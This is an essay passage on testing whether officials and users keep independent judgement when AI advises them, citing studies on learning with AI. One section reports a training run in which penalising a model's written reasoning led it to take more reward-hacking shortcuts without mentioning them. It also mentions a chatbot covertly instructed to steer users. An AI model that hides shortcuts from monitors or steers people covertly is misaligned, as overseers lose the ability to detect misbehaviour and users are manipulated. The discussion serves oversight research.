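Researchers can take the adviser away, give people unfamiliar cases, and score what they notice and how well they explain their decisions. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) has a design they could copy. Some participants did an office task with an AI assistant and others did it alone. Everyone then answered questions without AI, including one from an imaginary boss about the root cause of the problem. An official in B could likewise decide an application with the ranking's help and then explain the decision to the applicant's daughter without it.

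Researchers need to compare the results with how well the same officials did before they had the adviser, and with how well similar officials do who never had it. Otherwise, they may blame the adviser for a weakness the officials always had, or for the effects of something that changed for everyone, such as a heavier workload.

The timing of a test can also mislead. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who got 56% right. A week later they were only 3.9 points ahead, and the data were also compatible with no lasting gain. Both times, the two groups rated their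 own knowledge about equally, so only asking students how much they knew would have missed the difference in scores.

Failing such a test is not always a bad sign, since a good judge may do poorly without a law library. It matters more whether people notice when the adviser is wrong, so a fairer test would leave the adviser in place and have it give bad advice in a few cases.

### Arguing for the old value

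Mill thought that someone who knows only her own side of a case knows little even of that side. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan suggested an "ideological Turing test" to measure how well people understand an opposing view. They write answers as if they held that view, and readers try to tell these from the answers of people who really hold it.

In B, officials and retired assessors who believe loneliness should get more weight could each write the case for it, and other retired assessors would guess which texts were sincere. The baseline should be what the old value's real supporters can say for it, because people can be unable to defend an old value without their judgement being damaged. Nobody today can make a convincing case for trial by ordeal, for example. The test is also much less demanding than a duty to consider every promising new value, because it covers only a value that people's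 own society held until recently.

An official might pass the test by memorising the arguments or getting an AI to write them. A follow-up question about a new case makes this harder. For example, she could be asked what the old value implies for a widow who has many visitors but nobody she can talk to.

The test also requires a reliable record of the old value, and people's later accounts may not provide one. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month, then compare the values they had reported in a questionnaire with the values an AI inferred from their chats. Five preferred the AI's version. One of them had misread some questions, so the AI may have corrected a real mistake. But some participants found the AI's written reasons so persuasive that they revised their view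 of themselves on the spot. A record of what people decided and why, made before the change, would be safer than asking them afterwards.

### Judges who did not change

B could ask retired assessors, or assessors from a country that never used the ranking, to judge a sample of applicants without seeing the scores. B could then compare how often these assessors disagree with the officials and how often they disagree with each other. If two assessors disagree on 15% of applicants, a 15% disagreement rate between assessors and officials means little.

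A random sample might show hardly any disagreement, though, because B's ranking places most applicants about where the assessors would have. To see the problem, the assessors would have to look separately at applicants who live alone.

Outsiders can be wrong too. Someone who has never listened closely to jazz is a poor judge of whether Daniel's love of it is a mistake. Outsiders may also have changed in the same way without anyone noticing, for instance if the neighbouring country's assessors ask the same AI for advice at home. So their disagreement is a reason to look at a case again, and their agreement is reassuring only if their views are independent.

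It isn't enough for such judges to exist. They also need access to the cases and a way to make someone respond.

### Objections that change something

The obvious measure, the share of complaints that succeed, is ambiguous. Suppose B still had its panel, and successful appeals had fallen from 200 in every 1,000 before the ranking to 40 now. Officials might be making fewer mistakes, or the panel might be missing more of them.

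The government could find out by mixing made-up files with known errors in with the real ones. If the panel still catches 80% of the planted errors, the number of appeals with a real error has fallen from about 250 to about 50. If it now catches only 16%, the number is still about 250, because 40 divided by 0.16 is 250. This assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that the panel never grants an appeal without good reason.

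A panel might correct misspelt names and wrong birth dates all year without questioning how much loneliness should count towards a score. Objections to the standard therefore need to be counted separately from objections to individual scores. Neither count would include people who never complain, such as an old man who has stopped wanting visitors, so someone would also have to visit a sample of applicants who accepted their score.

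### Trying to go back

B could return a few randomly chosen districts to human assessors for two years and compare them with districts that kept the ranking. It would first learn whether it could still find enough people to do the job. Later it could compare how applicants fared, and whether officials who had worked under both systems changed their minds.

If nobody has tried a reversal, that may only mean that few people want one, as with the abolition of slavery. A failed trial can also mislead, because the new assessors might have trained on the ranking, or two years might be too short to relearn the work. Planters and freed people drew opposite conclusions when Jamaica's sugar production fell after emancipation, so both sides in a trial should say beforehand which results would count against their view.

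Some reversals are too harmful to try. No country should bring back slavery in a few counties as a test, and none needs to, because people can judge slavery from the testimony of those who lived under it.

### Countries A and B after fifteen years

The table fills in some details about the two invented countries, on the assumption that fifteen years have passed since each change.

| Question | Country A | Country B |
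|---|---|---|
| Can people judge without the adviser? | Yes. Families and voters weigh the question themselves | Few officials can tell a lonely applicant from a quiet one |
| Can they state the best case for the old value? | Yes. Newspapers still print it, and many people lived by it | Retired assessors can, but most officials can't |
| Are there unchanged judges? | Yes, including a party that wants the duty back | A shrinking number of retired assessors, whom nobody consults |
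| Do objections alter decisions? | Sometimes, through elections and new laws | Hardly ever. Officials treat them as requests for favours |
| Has anyone tried a reversal? | Only some families, who still take their parents in. A full reversal would be expensive | No. Parliament could order one in an afternoon but couldn't staff it |

A does worst on reversal, but the obstacles are money and small houses, which don't stop anyone from seeing a mistake. Someone who only asked how hard the law was to repeal would rate B above A.

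The answers depend on when someone asks. A month after B adopted the ranking, its officials could still judge without it and its assessors were looking for other work, so B would have done well on the first three questions, even though it had already decided to close the panel and stop the training. A could also do worse later. In sixty years, perhaps nobody there will remember living with a grandparent, and schoolchildren may think the old duty was only a way to save the state money.

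Adding the five answers into one score would be a mistake. A country whose officials judge badly on their own can still recover if experienced outsiders have the power to make them reconsider. B is in trouble because its officials have lost the skill of judging well and nobody who still has it gets a hearing.

### When the warning sign disappears

Answering all five questions depends on signs such as explanations, disagreements and complaints. A sign can disappear while the fault remains, especially if someone penalises the sign. An accident at Google provides unusually clear figures on this. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was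 accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. All these figures except the first come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

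The run was small and not part of any product. Google compared it with a similar run in which the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still useful to read, though less than before.

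This could happen without the model intending to hide anything, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and a shortcut scored better when the model didn't mention it. People can also produce the same result without planning to. Suppose B cuts the budget of every district that receives many complaints. A district can avoid the cut by treating applicants better or by making the complaint form longer, and the longer form is cheaper. Complaints then fall both in districts that treat applicants better and in those that lengthen the form.

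According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models against the monitors that read their reasoning, but uses what the monitors find to fix weak points in its training tasks. B could likewise use complaints to decide which parts of the ranking to repair, without rewarding or punishing anyone for the number of complaints. Mowshowitz thinks that precautions like Google's have kept the reasoning readable enough to monitor so far, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons.

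Measuring a fault directly, such as by counting how often a model cheats, is more informative than counting how often it admits the fault. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But there is no similar count of mistaken values, because people would first have to agree on which values are mistaken.

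People could come to treat the five questions as a requirement to satisfy. If B promoted officials who wrote a good case for the old value, a training company would soon sell them ready-made cases. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, discuss the same criticism of ethics checklists, that people think ticking the box meets the requirement. They suggest having groups argue over an incomplete list and add to it. B could also change its test cases every year and leave the marking to people whose careers don't depend on the result.

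### Hints instead of answers

The best-tested protection is an AI that helps people think without doing the work for them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the Turkish high school experiment, where students who could use GPT-4 freely did better in practice but worse in the exam. Another group used a tutor, based on the same model, that gave hints designed by teachers. They did 127% better in practice than students without AI, a far bigger gain than free use brought, and largely avoided the loss in the exam.

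*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that avoiding a loss is not the same as making a gain. The tutor more than doubled students' practice grades without making them clearly better on their own. So how well people do with an assistant, even a good one, is a very poor guide to what they can do without it.

Trying first and getting help afterwards may work in a similar way. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints about other people's faulty programs. Some saw an AI's hint from the start, some saw it only after writing their own, which they could then revise, and some had no AI. On a later test marked out of ten, the first group averaged 4.75, the second 5.67 and the third 5.70. This comparison includes only 55 students, and more than a third of those who began the course's pre-test never took the later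 test. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who used AI for hints also did about as well alone as people who had not had AI.

Newer trials of AI tutoring are more encouraging. *StudentBench* (2026) tested 2,383 students before and after an hour of study for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance test, and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked an AI's messages before students saw them and approved the vast majority unchanged. Students corrected their mistakes as well as they did with human tutors alone. But each student switched between AI and human help from session to session, so the trial couldn't measure what months of AI tutoring would do.

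Contractor and Reyes's results suggest that an AI doesn't always have to withhold answers, since their students learned more with an ordinary chatbot. Of those who used it, 61% used it mainly as a tutor, 9% mainly had it write for them, and 27% did both. The students who had it write for them handed in better essays than the control group at first, but had lost this advantage a week later when they wrote without AI. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. Across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations.

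However, everyone in their experiment had the same time to study. Students at home can stop as soon as the essay is done, and Rismanchian and colleagues' study of word problems suggests that many do. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

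None of these trials taught students to judge values. If a user described a quarrel with her sister, a hint might be to ask what her sister would say happened, instead of saying who was right. This would give the user practice at seeing the other side, but it wouldn't necessarily protect her from influence. The Hong Kong chatbot also moved people by raising points for them to think about, all of them on one side. A person given hints can still do her own reasoning while someone else steers it, so for values it also matters who picks the hints.

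### Prompts to check oneself

An AI can also ask people to check their own thinking before it continues. *EduGuard* (2026) is a programming tutor that asks students to trace a loop, predict what a program will print, or explain why a condition failed. In a small pilot, its users learned more and relied on it less. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* is more relevant to the willingness to reconsider. In this study of students from poor families, an AI mentor that asked about strategy and reflection but could not give answers helped students direct their own learning.

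Prompts that ask people to predict a result seem more promising than labels warning about flattery, which changed what people thought of a chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A label only tells people to be careful, while making a prediction lets them see when they are wrong. But people rarely get such quick feedback on moral questions. A woman who misjudges her brother may never find out, whereas a student learns within a second that her program printed the wrong number.

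Richardson and colleagues propose auditing how much of the work a person still does when an AI helps her. The audits would check who makes attempts and revises them, who tolerates uncertainty, and who decides which problems are worth solving. The last of these matters most for values. An official who checks the ranking's arithmetic all day would look busy in any log, even if she never considered what people deserve.

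### Approval after the event

Users often approve of disempowering replies when they receive them, so a developer that trains its models on immediate ratings risks encouraging such replies. The developer could ask for ratings weeks or months later. A man who left his wife on a chatbot's advice would rate the advice after living with the result.

The case for collecting ratings later is mostly indirect. Users rated conversations badly when they had acted on advice and regretted it, so later ratings should contain more of the information developers need. But fewer people would provide them, and many things besides one conversation affect how, for example, a marriage turns out.

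The standpoint problem also applies to later approval. Asking users whether they approve of a change can reveal regret, but those whose values the chatbot has changed may be delighted with the result, like the vampires. So developers should not rely on users' ratings alone. They could ask some users, with their consent, to judge an unfamiliar quarrel without AI, or ask a user's friend whether the user still listens to her. Developers would need to keep these answers out of training, or models might learn to change users so that they give answers that score well.

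### Several advisers

Asking several AI systems protects people only if their mistakes differ. Letting the systems argue does little to create such differences. Richardson and colleagues report research showing that when similar AI agents debate, each round leaves their beliefs unchanged on average, so the debate adds little to a simple majority vote.

B would gain more from mixing different kinds of adviser. One could be the AI, another an assessor who visits the applicant before seeing the score, and a third someone who has received home care. The government would then have to tell officials where the three disagree, because averaging their judgments would hide the cases in which loneliness matters.

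Advisers can lose their independence without anyone noticing. If the assessor learns that her managers count each disagreement with the AI as an error, she will soon look at the AI's score before making her own judgement.

### Decisions that expire

B's parliament could have adopted the ranking for ten years, after which it would lapse unless a new vote renewed it. In the earlier model, outside help that added about 1% a year to B's correction rate was enough to keep its expected harm below A's. A review every ten years would provide roughly that much if it had a one in ten chance of finding the mistake. That is a low requirement, but reviews would have to keep meeting it after the last assessor has retired.

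Expiry dates have a mixed record in practice. Congress set them for several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, and then repeatedly renewed those powers with few changes. When the powers came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The deadline forced a vote, but the result differed from earlier renewals largely because Edward Snowden had leaked documents about the programme two years before.

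So an expiry date works best together with something that produces new information. B could require some districts to keep human assessors throughout the ten years. This would cost money, but members of parliament would have something to compare the ranking with, and B would still have people who could train others.

### What developers say they want

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its AI model, Claude, to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is that Claude nudging people towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, because Claude talks with so many people.

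The document also gives a test for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to Colburn's idea of covert influence. The Hong Kong chatbot would clearly fail it, because it was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing.

In its constitution for general-use Claude models, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. This standard is sensible for code but less safe for values, because a person who has come to depend on Claude's moral verdicts might endorse that dependence with weakened judgment.

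The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have similar rules. OpenAI's models must not steer users to pursue an agenda of the models' own, including by leaving out certain viewpoints, and should not flatter users.

Such principles give outsiders something to hold a company to, but they don't show how its models behave. Claude was one of three chatbots that moved people's priorities towards self-interest in an experiment, even though researchers had told the chatbots not to argue for any value. A company could therefore follow its principles sincerely and still move millions of people's priorities in one direction. To find out whether this was happening, it would have to test regularly what users can do without its model, let outsiders choose the test cases, and publish the results.

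### What the protections cost

Help that makes people think takes longer. The students who wrote their own hint before seeing the AI's spent the most time on the exercise. Withholding help can also make work less pleasant, since Contractor and Reyes's students enjoyed learning 11% more when they could use AI. A woman who has one evening to appeal against her father's score needs the letter, and a chatbot that answers with questions does not protect her.

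Protections can be paternalistic too. In the office experiment, 62% of the people who had worked without AI wanted to see the task with the assistant switched on. Adults are entitled to hand over work they find dull and to take a trusted friend's word on a moral question. A chatbot that gave only hints would take away that choice, and many would switch to another company's.

The objection is stronger when people decide for themselves than when they decide for others. If a man asks a chatbot whether he should forgive his brother, it can offer him questions and give an opinion if he insists. An official who decides who gets care has less right to an easy answer, because her mistakes harm the applicant. B could fairly require her to visit some applicants without seeing their scores, much as airlines require pilots to practise flying by hand.

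The most serious problem with these protections is that they can let people who hold a bad old value block its replacement. In 1830, many of the people who did not yet support abolition were slaveholders, and a rule requiring the consent of people whose values had not changed would have let them stop it. Repeated reviews and trial reversals would also have given them more chances to win, and any delay would have prolonged slavery.

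One answer is to let defenders of an old value testify, examine cases and publish what they find before everyone votes, but give them no veto over the change. Expiry dates need similar care, because if A's reform lapsed automatically, the old duty would return whenever parliament was deadlocked. Parliament could instead be required to choose between the reform and the old duty, with the reform staying in force until it did.

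The five questions should apply to old values too. Slaveholders in the American South would have done badly on them. They burned abolitionist mail, made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and refused to treat a slave's escape as an objection to slavery. A reformer in 1840 could have pointed this out without first persuading anyone that slavery was wrong, and could have asked why anyone should give the benefit of the doubt to a value that needed so much protection from criticism.
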